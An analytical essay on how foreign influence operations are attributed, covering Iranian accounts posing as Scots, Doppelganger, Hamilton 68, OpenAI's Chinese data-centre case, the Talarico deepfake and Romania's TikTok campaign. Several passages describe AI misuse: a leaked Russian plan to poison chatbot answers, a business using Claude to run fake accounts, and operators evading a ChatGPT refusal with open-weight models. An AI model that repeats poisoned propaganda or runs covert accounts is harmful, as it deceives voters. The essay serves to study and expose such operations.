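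It is hard to explain why a group of accounts that each post several times a day would stop together in both June and January unless the people behind them were in Iran, though a real Scottish nationalist might well take a break in either month. A control group would make the evidence even stronger, but the outlet doesn't report how many ordinary pro-independence or pro-Union accounts went quiet on the same days.

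The silence can't support much larger counts of fake accounts. Cyabra judged about 1,300 of 5,083 accounts discussing independence inauthentic, or 26%. UK Defence Journal reports that a politician cited that figure in a letter to a British minister. Cyabra says these accounts published more than 3,000 posts in six weeks. If that was most of their output, the average account posted about twice in six weeks and had roughly a 40% chance of posting nothing in any 16 days. Such an account can "go dark" even if nothing happens in Iran. Clemson's accounts averaged about 3,000 posts each over their lifetime, so their silence is much stronger evidence.

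Accounts that keep posting through a shutdown may still be Iranian. The government grants some people access to the global internet, and a spokesperson confirmed that it goes to those who "share the government's voice", according to *Countering Misinformation* (2026) by ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) found approved accounts publishing steadily on X while most Iranians were offline. Technical measurements can mislead too. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) found that many networks that appeared to have survived a shutdown had been routed through foreign providers all along, so the shutdown never applied to them.

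A second Clemson investigation shows how the outage test can miss an operation. In March 2026, *From Texas to Tehran* (Murray and Linvill, 2026) identified at least 62 accounts affiliated with the IRGC, some posing as people in Scotland and Ireland and others in Texas or Venezuela. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February, these accounts switched to footage of Iranian strikes, so anyone relying on silence alone would have cleared them. *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that one supposed Briton had copied another account's post and accidentally put a Persian character at the start of a hashtag.

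### X's location labels

In November 2025, X began showing where an account appears to be based, which country's app store its user connected through, and how often its username had changed. Users soon noticed that several popular pro-Trump accounts appeared to be run from Nigeria, Bangladesh or eastern Europe. One of them, "MAGA NATION", had nearly 400,000 followers.

The labels on UK Defence Journal's sample showed the Iranian app store and connections through VPN servers in the Netherlands. UK Defence Journal called this proof that the accounts were run from inside Iran. It is good evidence, because an operator who hides an IP address with a VPN may forget that the app store also reveals a country. An Iranian emigrant in Amsterdam might have the same two labels, but that wouldn't explain why the accounts went silent during Iran's shutdowns. Together, the labels and the silence make it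 very likely that the operators were in Iran. They don't show whether the operators worked for the IRGC. The evidence for that link is still Clemson's.

Some labels were also wrong. X soon removed the field showing the country where an account was created, admitting it was unreliable for older accounts. Travel and VPNs can cause errors too. The feature listed Motasem Dalloul, a journalist in Gaza, as based in Poland, and Israel's foreign ministry presented this as proof that he was a fraud. Dalloul responded with a video of himself in Gaza. People there often connect through foreign mobile services, which could explain the label.

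Even a correct location label doesn't show that an account is part of an influence operation. X pays popular accounts for engagement, so a man in Lagos who posts about American politics may be doing it for the money. The labels were probably most informative in their first few days, before operators had time to prepare. An operator who now wants to pose as a Scot can use a phone registered to a British app store.

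### Doppelganger in court and in leaked files

Outside evidence has confirmed the attribution of Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that copied the websites of Western newspapers, more fully than any other. In September 2022 EU DisinfoLab published an investigation that pointed to actors in Russia without naming an organisation. Three months later Meta named two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency. The EU sanctioned both in July 2023, and the United States did so in March 2024. Outsiders still had to trust the companies and governments that made the attribution.

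The US Justice Department published much of the missing evidence on 4 September 2024, when it seized 32 domains. The FBI affidavit supporting the seizure included the Social Design Agency's own project proposals and notes from meetings at the Russian Presidential Administration. The affidavit described the two companies and a third organisation, ANO Dialog, as working under the direction of the administration, particularly Sergei Kiriyenko, its first deputy chief of staff. One proposal, the "Good Old USA Project", set out how to influence American voters.

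The affidavit confirmed that Meta had named the right companies. It also included evidence of who gave the orders, which the public attributions had lacked, so the case could move to "state-ordered" on Healey's scale of state responsibility. An affidavit is one side's account, and no defendant has contested this one at trial. However, the internal documents came from a different source than Meta's account data, so they provided an independent check.

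Later that month the Estonian news site Delfi and several German news organisations published reports based on a separate leak from the Social Design Agency. The files matched the affidavit on the agency's role and its ties to the Kremlin. They also contained the agency's own performance reports, in which it claimed that its bots had written 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. Even if accurate, that figure doesn't show how many people read the comments.

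The agency also collected Western articles and fact-checks about Doppelganger and presented them to its funders as results, which fits Rid's complaint about anxious Western coverage. The leaked files are therefore more reliable evidence of who hired the agency than of what it achieved.

The same caution applies to its plans for AI. Res Publica, a Lithuanian news site, reports that the leaked material described operations to "poison" chatbots' answers so that people who asked about local politicians or an upcoming election would receive pro-Kremlin replies. A proposal written to win funding is good evidence of intent, but an analyst would need to find the poisoned answers, or at least the material meant to produce them, before recording an AI-enabled operation.

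### Hamilton 68 and Alabama

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, launched Hamilton 68, an online dashboard showing the hashtags and topics popular among about 600 Twitter accounts that the project linked to Russian influence efforts. Journalists often cited it as showing what "Russian bots" were promoting. The project did not publish the list of accounts, and one reason it gave was that the operators would then change their behaviour.

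Twitter's staff used the dashboard's requests for data to work out which accounts it tracked. In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal emails showing that Yoel Roth, a senior trust and safety employee when they were written, had examined 644 accounts and found that only 36 were registered in Russia. Many of the others seemed to belong to ordinary Americans, Canadians and Britons, often conservatives. Roth wanted Twitter to challenge the dashboard publicly, but the company didn't.

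The alliance replied that it had always said some accounts merely amplified Russian themes and that reporters had ignored this, which is a fair criticism of the reporting. The 36 accounts are also a minimum, since a Russian operator can register an account through another country. But a dashboard that mixes Russian state media, covert accounts and people who simply agree with them can't show what Russia is doing. Because the list was secret, the people on it couldn't object, and the public took more than five years to learn what was wrong.

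Evidence of Russian support for Roy Moore, the Republican candidate in Alabama's 2017 Senate race, may have been planted. The press reported that October that thousands of Russian-looking accounts had begun to follow Moore on Twitter, and his campaign blamed Democrats. In December 2018 The New York Times revealed a secret project by Democratic-leaning technology experts, paid for with $100,000 from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. In an internal report, the group took credit for an "elaborate 'false flag' operation" to suggest that a Russian botnet was helping Moore.

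Jonathon Morgan, a participant who had also helped to build Hamilton 68, said the project was a small experiment and denied responsibility for the botnet. Hoffman apologised and said he had not known what the money was for. It is therefore uncertain who created the followers. The boast comes from a report people wrote about their own work, and they had the same reason to exaggerate as the Social Design Agency. Either way, the followers' apparent nationality was not evidence of Russian support for Moore, because anyone can buy followers with Russian names for someone else's account.

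### How often attributions are right

Outside evidence has clearly tested only a handful of attributions. Doppelganger and the Guccifer 2.0 hacking persona were correctly attributed to Russia. The Scottish accounts were correctly attributed to Iran, but the IRGC's role remains untested. Hamilton 68 was wrong about many of its accounts, and the reports of Russian support for Moore relied on followers that are not proof of it.

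Counting three of these five attributions as right gives an accuracy of 60%, which is almost useless as an estimate. Even if the five were a random sample of all published attributions, the true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The cases are also dissimilar. A company's finding from login records has little in common with a newspaper's remark about a candidate's followers.

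The attributions that can be checked in these ways are not a random sample. Prosecutors choose cases in which they have good evidence, so court records over-represent correct attributions. Mistaken attributions come to light when someone has the motive and the access to look for them, as Taibbi did after Twitter's new owner opened its files. Outages test only attributions to countries that lose their connections, so they are unlikely to reveal much about operators in the United States or Israel. Small operations rarely attract a prosecutor, a leaker or a hostile journalist, so their attributions may never be checked.

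A proper test of attributions would need comparison cases, as a similar problem in computer security shows. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026) examined which public sources give useful warning of cyberattacks. It compared 54 confirmed attacks with 12 cases in which a serious weakness existed but no harm became public. The main American database of software vulnerabilities had relevant entries for 11 of the 54 attacks and 11 of the 12 comparison cases. A study of attacks alone would have missed that the database records weaknesses whether or not anyone exploits them.

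Many studies of influence operations examine suspected accounts, but few compare them with genuine ones. Before the next shutdown, researchers could publish a list of suspected accounts and a list of similar accounts whose owners are known, then count how many on each list fall silent. The result would apply only to those lists. Emeksiz and colleagues warn that a defender would not see the accuracy they measured, because their sample had 54 attacks for every 12 false alarms, unlike real life. Similarly, if an analyst is right about 90% of accounts in a sample that is half fake, a much larger share of their accusations would be false in a population where fakes are rare.

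## How political disputes change which operations are named

Politics affects which attributions anyone publishes. A company may look hardest for campaigns that hurt its business. A government may know who ran an operation and not say so publicly. Politicians may claim that a foreign power is behind people who disagree with them. Researchers may give up the subject after losing grants or access to data, or after paying large legal bills.

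| Mechanism | What happens | Usual effect on counts |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter has a stake | A company or government publishes the operations that threaten its interests and neglects others | Up for operations against the reporter, down for the rest |
| The government declines to name a sponsor | Officials know more than they publish | Down, mostly in counts by sponsor |
| Politicians discredit critics by alleging a foreign link | Domestic opinion enters the record as foreign | Up at first, though a false alarm can make people slower to publish the next case |
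| Researchers lose money, data or legal safety | Fewer people look for operations | Down |

### OpenAI and the data-centre campaign

On 10 June 2026, OpenAI published two Chinese cases together, which it named "Tech and Tariffs" and "Data Center Bandwagon". In the second, ChatGPT accounts produced posts blaming AI data centres for rising electricity bills. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and used VPNs, because OpenAI does not offer its models in China. They asked for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, which sets what power companies earn for guaranteeing future supply, and based them on reporting in a real regional newspaper. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the results next to links to real news stories.

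The best evidence came from work reports that the users gave ChatGPT to edit. One explained how to build believable Facebook personas, keep backup accounts and hide from the platform that the accounts worked together. OpenAI concluded that the users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial-level governments. The users also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, which an American campaigner would have had little reason to do.

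This is strong evidence that people in China ran the accounts as a job, but weaker evidence of who wanted the posts. OpenAI did not show that a provincial government had ordered anything about data centres. A contractor might have chosen the topic on its own to have something to put in its next report.

OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own activity. Ben Nimmo, who leads its investigations, told reporters that the operation had not created the debate over data centres, which "existed already."

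OpenAI has an interest in that debate because it needs data centres. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed American projects worth more than $150 billion in 2025. OpenAI is pushing to build more, so it benefits if people think some of the opposition is foreign. It also wrote partly as an advocate, calling AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership".

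OpenAI's interest doesn't make its evidence false. OpenAI itself reported that the campaign had failed, which made its report less useful to anyone who wanted to blame China for the protests. It also publishes cases with no obvious bearing on its building plans, such as the Russian and Iranian campaigns to plant propaganda in news outlets described in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

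Selective publication is the bigger problem. Suppose a company bans ten small operations in a year, two of which concern AI policy. If it publishes both of those but only two of the other eight, AI policy accounts for half of its published cases but only 20% of the operations it banned. Readers would get the wrong idea of what operators care about even if every published case were accurate. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many small operations it banned without describing them.

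### Accusing critics of foreign backing

Prominent Republicans were already blaming foreigners for opposition to data centres when OpenAI published its evidence. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had told Fox Business in May that places trying to build them were "getting bombarded" with foreign propaganda. Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the White House and the FBI about a week before OpenAI's announcement. On the day of the announcement, Senator Tom Cotton asked Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche to investigate foreign influence "led by the Chinese Communist Party".

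WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* identifies a report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, as a key source for these claims. The institute alleged that a chain of non-profit funding connected popular campaigns against data centres to foreign funders, including the Chinese Communist Party. Kevin O'Leary, an investor who is developing a controversial data centre in Utah, used one of the institute's graphics in a video.

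OpenAI's evidence concerned fake accounts, not money, so it doesn't support this allegation. The institute also pointed to Chinese state media stories about rising energy costs, but American outlets have run many similar stories, so the Chinese ones provide little evidence either way.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that wants sanctions on Chinese influence contractors, presented the Republican letters as a sign that others shared OpenAI's concerns. But the letters asked for investigations, and the House letter drew on the Bitcoin Policy Institute. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) also attributes the campaign to operators acting "on behalf of Beijing", whereas OpenAI had described a private company with provincial clients. FDD has a better argument from precedent. In 2022 a Chinese operation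 used accounts posing as Texans to oppose rare earth processing plants, so a similar campaign against data centres was predictable.

Researchers who looked for a larger campaign did not find one. Graphika had followed opposition to data centres on several platforms for a year. Its analyst Dina Sadek told WIRED that the company had seen no organised or large operation traceable to a foreign actor, with two exceptions. One was a network of AI-generated personas that occasionally mentioned American technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may have existed only to make money. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR, "We haven't found much."

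Researchers without OpenAI's data could easily miss an operation as small as the one OpenAI found, but they would probably notice one big enough to explain public opposition to data centres. More than half of Americans polled by the climate outlet Heatmap supported a moratorium on data centre development.

The dispute is therefore mostly about scale and significance. The sceptics WIRED quoted doubted the funding claims and thought any foreign interference was adding to existing tensions. They did not challenge OpenAI's finding that people in China had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026), in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, still expected the finding to strengthen Republican claims of foreign meddling. Those claims would raise the total in any database that records allegations.

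Democrats have gained from the same kind of mistake. In October 2020, 51 former intelligence officials signed a letter about emails from the laptop of Hunter Biden, son of the Democratic presidential candidate, Joe Biden. They wrote that the release of the emails had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation", but acknowledged that they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Joe Biden cited the letter in a debate. The laptop was genuine, and federal prosecutors later used it as evidence at Hunter's trial.

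The episode also affected how Meta viewed such warnings. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress in a 2024 letter that the FBI had warned the company about a possible Russian operation concerning the Biden family, and that Meta should not have reduced the reach of the laptop story while it waited for fact-checkers. Companies and officials who have publicly made such an error have reason to hesitate over the next attribution, even if it is correct.

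### The Talarico video and the official response

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an X account posted two videos of a man who claimed to be a former pupil of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. The man falsely accused Talarico, who used to be a teacher, of sexually assaulting him. The real former pupil told the fact-checking site Lead Stories that the man in the videos was someone else and that no assault had happened. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the videos drew hundreds of thousands of views within a day and that chatbots repeated the claim.

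Graphika took a day to attribute the videos. It had high confidence that the Russian operation Storm-1516 had made them and thought they were very likely deepfakes, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026). The threat intelligence company Alethea and Clemson University also tied them to Storm-1516, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026).

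Most of the public evidence is behavioural. In *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video*, published in a partisan newsletter, Sellers (2026) reports that someone had created the account in September, about 15 marketing bots reposted the accusation, and larger political accounts then picked it up. Linvill described the story as "recycled". Storm-1516 had told nearly the same lie in October 2024 about Tim Walz, another former teacher, who was the Democratic candidate for vice-president at the time.

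An American copycat could have reused the plot of the famous Walz hoax and hired similar bots. The attribution is still likely to be right, because three teams that know Storm-1516's habits agreed on it, but their investigations weren't fully independent, since they could all see the same posts. The further claim that Russian military intelligence was responsible comes from earlier attributions of Storm-1516, such as the one DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) cites, and not from anything published about these two videos.

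In 2024, an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told reporters within about a week of the Walz hoax that Russian influence actors had created it. In 2026 the agencies were also following Russian activity, but the public learned of their conclusions from leaks and from members of Congress. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) summarises a New York Times report from 18 September on classified assessments that the Kremlin had authorised a new online campaign. American officials told the newspaper that the campaign seemed less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones.

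The day after the Talarico videos appeared, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, described a classified briefing they had requested. Warner said that Russia "is going after Democrats". The White House, the intelligence director's office and the Russian embassy did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to the Reuters story *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* (Landay, 2026). Moscow has denied meddling in earlier American elections.

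In *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*, Matishak (2026) reports that the assessment also covered China, Iran and North Korea. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, had arranged another briefing for the following week. Neither Landay nor Matishak quotes a Republican on the videos.

Shalev (2026), in *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked*, found no statement naming Russia from the director of national intelligence, the FBI or CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, as of the night before the election. This is weak evidence, because Shalev writes a partisan newsletter and may have missed a statement, but it fits the rest of the record.

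When Warner mentioned Talarico, he cited news reports that relied on the private researchers. Local coverage had the same origin, as *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign* (Koithan, 2026) relayed the New York Times. Some readers still took the briefing as official confirmation that Russia had made the videos, and Sellers put the false accusation and the words "US Intelligence Confirms Broader Russian Campaign" in a single headline. The classified assessment may contain separate evidence about the videos, but nobody has said so in public.

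Landay noted that President Trump had recently eased sanctions on Russia, and critics could see the silence as a favour to Moscow. One would also expect silence from an administration that thinks federal officials should stay out of arguments about political content, or from agencies that had not finished their analysis. We can't tell which explanation is right from the silence alone. The administration did not hide the subject from Congress, either. Warner and Himes said their access had improved under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*).

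Warner and Himes had a stake too. Two weeks before an election, their party stood to benefit if voters heard that Russia opposed it. They also feared that Trump would dispute the results by alleging foreign hacking, so they had reason to stress that no country was trying to tamper with votes. Both statements can be true, and Himes accepted that Republicans who support Ukraine might also be targets.

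A count of only the operations that the US government had publicly attributed would include the Walz hoax but not the Talarico videos. Because officials had stopped announcing Russian activity, it would appear to have fallen between the two elections. A count based on researchers' attributions would include both, along with the fake news videos about Democratic Senate candidates that Graphika attributed to Operation Overload in September, in *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections*.

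Neither count would include a deepfake of Talarico that the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released in March. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes the video, in which a computer-altered Talarico recites remarks about white men to the camera. The committee ran it as its own advertisement, so it was not an influence operation in the sense used here, even if viewers found it misleading.

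### Romania and the TikTok campaign

Romanian officials published their suspicions and acted on them. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist who had declared no campaign spending, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. The notes described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and a user called "bogpr" who had paid $381,000 in a month to people promoting Georgescu. They discussed Russia's hostile aims in Romania and compared part of the campaign with a Russian one in Ukraine, but did not show that Russia had paid for anything.

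Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Its ruling concerned voter manipulation and undeclared campaign financing, and did not depend on a finding that Russia was the sponsor.

On 20 December the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one part of the TikTok campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate in the race. The party's agency had used an influencer platform, FameUp, to commission videos from about 130 people on the qualities a president should have, without naming a candidate. The videos ended up promoting Georgescu. The party confirmed that it had paid for a campaign but said that someone had altered the hashtag and diverted the campaign.

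| Part of the campaign | Who paid | Public evidence that Russia was the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| About 130 influencers and their hashtag | The National Liberal Party, which says someone hijacked its campaign | A resemblance to a Russian campaign in Ukraine |
| Payments by "bogpr", whom prosecutors identified as the Romanian programmer Bogdan Peșchir | Peșchir, whose own backers, if any, remain unproven | None in the declassified notes |
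| About 25,000 coordinated accounts | Not established | Russia's general motive, and the pattern of coordination |

At least one part of the TikTok campaign began with a mainstream Romanian party, so the claim that Russia ran all of it no longer fits the evidence. This doesn't rule out Russian involvement, because a campaign can be hijacked by someone other than the person who paid for it, and the remaining accounts are still unexplained. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, described a wider Russian hybrid campaign when he announced that Georgescu would stand trial over an alleged plot that followed the annulment. Georgescu denies wrongdoing.

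A foreign explanation spared the National Liberals some embarrassment and made the annulment easier to defend. A purely domestic one suited Georgescu's supporters and critics abroad such as the US vice-president, JD Vance, who said in Munich in February 2025 that Romania had acted on "the flimsy suspicions of an intelligence agency". The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, made a more careful version of the same complaint, saying that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone, because nobody can verify it.

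Analysts could record the Romanian case in a database as zero to three operations. An analyst who records only proven foreign operations would enter none, and one who accepts the prosecutor's account would enter at least one. An analyst who counts each covert part separately might enter three, including a party's campaign that may have been covert only because it did not disclose who paid for it.

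### Changes in US agencies

President Trump signed an executive order titled *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order accused the Biden administration of using the fight against "misinformation" to suppress Americans' speech, and declared that "government censorship of speech is intolerable in a free society". Over the next seven months, the administration closed or shrank the main federal bodies that worked on foreign influence.

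| Body | What happened | The reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 | To free resources and "end risks of further weaponization" |
| CISA's election work | The agency put staff who had worked on election misinformation on leave in February and ended funding for an election security information centre in March | Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said the agency had strayed from its mission |
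| State Department office on foreign information manipulation | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April | Rubio said it had spent millions to "actively silence and censor the voices of Americans" |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, in the intelligence director's office | Director Tulsi Gabbard announced its dismantling in August and moved its core functions elsewhere | Gabbard's office called it redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing speech |

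The State Department office succeeded the Global Engagement Center, which closed in December 2024 after Congress declined to extend its authority. Republicans in Congress had accused the centre of supporting organisations that harmed conservative American news outlets.

Some evidence supports the free-speech complaint. Zuckerberg wrote in his letter that senior Biden administration officials had "repeatedly pressured" Meta to remove posts about COVID-19, including humour and satire. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to such contacts because the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not rule on whether officials had broken the law. Foreign operators also imitate Americans and repost what they say, so an office that tracks the operators will inevitably come across lawful speech.

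The complaint is less convincing as a reason to publish nothing, because officials can name a foreign sponsor without asking a platform to remove anything, as they did with the Walz hoax. Supporters of the closures can answer that a public accusation from an intelligence agency affects what platforms and voters do, as the laptop affair showed.

The government has kept some of its capacity. Intelligence agencies still produced the assessments that Warner and Himes received, and Gabbard's reorganisation was supposed to preserve the centre's expertise. Help for those outside the federal government seems to have suffered more. States and companies reported getting less of it before the 2026 midterms, according to *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Federal attributions from before and after 2025 were made under different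 reporting policies, so comparisons across years should treat 2025 as a break in the series.

### Pressure on researchers

Academic researchers came under pressure before Trump returned to office. In 2020 the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition led by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Washington, collected misleading posts about the election and reported some of them to platforms. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, under Jim Jordan, argued that federal officials had used the partnership to censor Americans indirectly. The committee demanded documents and interviews, and conservative activists sued the researchers.

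The researchers replied that they had just passed on links and that the platforms had decided what to do with them. By the partnership's own count, platforms labelled, blocked or removed only 35% of the links it reported. Critics objected to the project regardless of that percentage, because many of the posts were lawful and came from Americans. Stanford had spent heavily on lawyers by the time it wound down most of the observatory's work in 2024.

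Research funding became scarcer the following year. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, said it would not support work on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech. It also cancelled existing grants, including some on how false information spreads. The policy did not single out research on foreign states, but it could affect that research because projects that study Russian accounts often have to study the Americans who repeat their claims.

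Access to data had been shrinking since 2023, when X ended free use of the tool academics used to collect posts. That year it also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had criticised it. A federal judge threw out the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech", and X appealed. Even a failed lawsuit can cost a small organisation more than its yearly research budget.

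In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and the heads of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organising efforts to make American platforms punish opinions they opposed. Those targeted called the decision an attack on free speech. None was best known for tracing covert operations, but a foreign analyst who does that work and needs an American visa could reasonably take the bans as a warning.

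The EU has pushed in the opposite direction. In the same month, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. American officials described the fine as an attack on American companies. EU enforcement may give researchers in Europe better data than their American colleagues have, which would shift the known cases towards operations aimed at Europeans even if operators had not changed their targets.

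Losing independent researchers also makes the other distortions harder to correct. In June 2026 Graphika and Linvill undercut a claim that suited Republicans. Without them, the public would have had to rely on a company that wanted data centres. In October they supported a claim that suited Democrats, for which the public would otherwise have had only two Democrats' account of a classified briefing.

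## Measuring AI's contribution and an operation's reach

People usually ask what AI did for an influence operation and how many people the operation reached, but published reports often treat these as one question. An operator's use of ChatGPT doesn't show that ChatGPT made the operation bigger or more convincing, though readers may assume it did.

A five-step scale of AI's contribution is more informative than the label "AI-enabled," which fits both an operator who had a chatbot correct a memo and one whose software runs a thousand accounts. Meta found generative AI in every influence network in its August 2026 report, so the label no longer distinguishes recent cases from one another.

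| Step | What AI does | A published case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. None shown | Nothing that investigators have found | Russian payments to right-leaning American influencers in 2024 |
| 2. Support | Translates, edits or writes code | A Chinese user who had ChatGPT polish status reports on covert operations |
| 3. Content | Writes posts and articles, or makes images and video | "Trolling Stone", which defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina |
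| 4. Planning | Helps to choose targets, messages or tactics | A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network, who wanted help drawing up covert campaigns in Africa |
| 5. Running accounts | Decides what accounts do, with little supervision | In part, an influence business that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 |

The cases at steps 2 to 4 come from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February.

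An analyst should place an operation at the highest step the evidence supports and treat the result as a minimum. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the influencer payments without mentioning AI, but an influencer could have asked a chatbot for a script. The ladder also ranks operations by the kind of AI use, not the amount, so an operator who translates 10,000 articles with AI stays at step 2, while one who asks a chatbot a single question about tactics reaches step 4.

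Anthropic's case only partly belongs at step 5. The business used Claude to decide whether its fake accounts should comment on, like or share other users' posts, but people chose the clients and their political aims. In *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue says he worries about AI agents running a whole campaign, from reconnaissance to distribution. The operators in OpenAI's February report still relied on human labour. Trolling Stone's instructions to a contractor in Pakistan required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports.

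### How investigators detect AI use

The best evidence of AI's contribution is a match between a developer's logs and a public post. In an operation OpenAI called "Fish Food", a user connected to Rybar generated seven tweets with one prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each from a different account. Matching still works when operators edit the text a little. Trolling Stone's operators removed the long dashes that people associate with chatbots, but otherwise published one article almost exactly as ChatGPT had written it. A Ghanaian website ran an article from another operation after someone had deleted the dashes, leaving the sentences garbled.

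Operators sometimes reveal their use of AI by publishing notes the model added to its output. An article on the Russian-linked site DCWeekly ended with a statement that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had generated it. Anyone could read the statement, so detecting the use of AI didn't require help from OpenAI.

Without logs or operators' mistakes to go on, investigators have to judge from the finished text, image or video. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. In a sample of 1,000 posts, 100 of them AI-written, it would flag 90 correctly and 45 wrongly, so a third of its flags would be false. Graphika avoided claiming certainty when it called the videos attacking James Talarico "very likely" deepfakes.

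Correctly identifying a comment as AI-written does not show that it came from an influence operation. Drozdiak cites a Pew survey in which roughly half of American adults said they use chatbots, so many real people presumably post AI-written comments too. An investigator who treats AI text as a sign of an influence operation will accuse some of them.

### The open-weight blind spot

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

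OpenAI then searched for a hashtag named in the report and found it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, alongside memes about Takaichi. None of the material appeared to come from OpenAI's models. The owner of one Pixiv account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and so had probably used another company's model or one running on a private computer.

According to the user's other reports, a single province had 300 operators, and teams there had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese language models that anyone can download, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in pictures. OpenAI could not confirm this, and a police unit reporting to its superiors has reason to sound up to date. The Takaichi campaign is firmer evidence, because one developer's refusal did not stop the operators.

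The operation's place on the ladder depends on what evidence the observer has. OpenAI could establish from its logs only that the user had asked for editing, which is step 2, and had been refused help with planning. A researcher who saw only the Pixiv cartoons would choose step 3. If the user's reports are accurate, the teams used local models for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, and nobody outside the operation can tell how much of the planning those models did.

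OpenAI learned of the wider effort only because the user used ChatGPT for the paperwork. Developers' reports therefore probably undercount operators who have good local models and the staff to run them. Platforms can still find such operators through their accounts, but they may classify the case as "none shown".

### DCWeekly before and after AI

To measure what AI added to an operation, a researcher has to estimate what the operator would have done without it, not just show that the operator used it. Fish Food's tweets make a simple test because they all came from one prompt. The most successful had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that audience size mattered more than the fact that AI had written the text.

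*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) makes a more thorough comparison. It studies DCWeekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian operation that planted invented stories, including one that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Until 20 September 2023, the site filled its pages with articles copied almost word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. From that date, it reworded stories published elsewhere but kept their facts, quotations and pictures. The BBC did not expose the site until December, so Wack and colleagues could compare the periods before and after the change without the effects of exposure. They collected 22,889 articles from April to November.

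| What they measured | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Articles a day, relative to the busier months before the switch | 1 | 2.4 |
| Main sources | RT and The Gateway Pundit | Fox News and Russian state media |
| Mix of topics in an average article | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Average score for mentioning guns, from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Average score for mentioning crime, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

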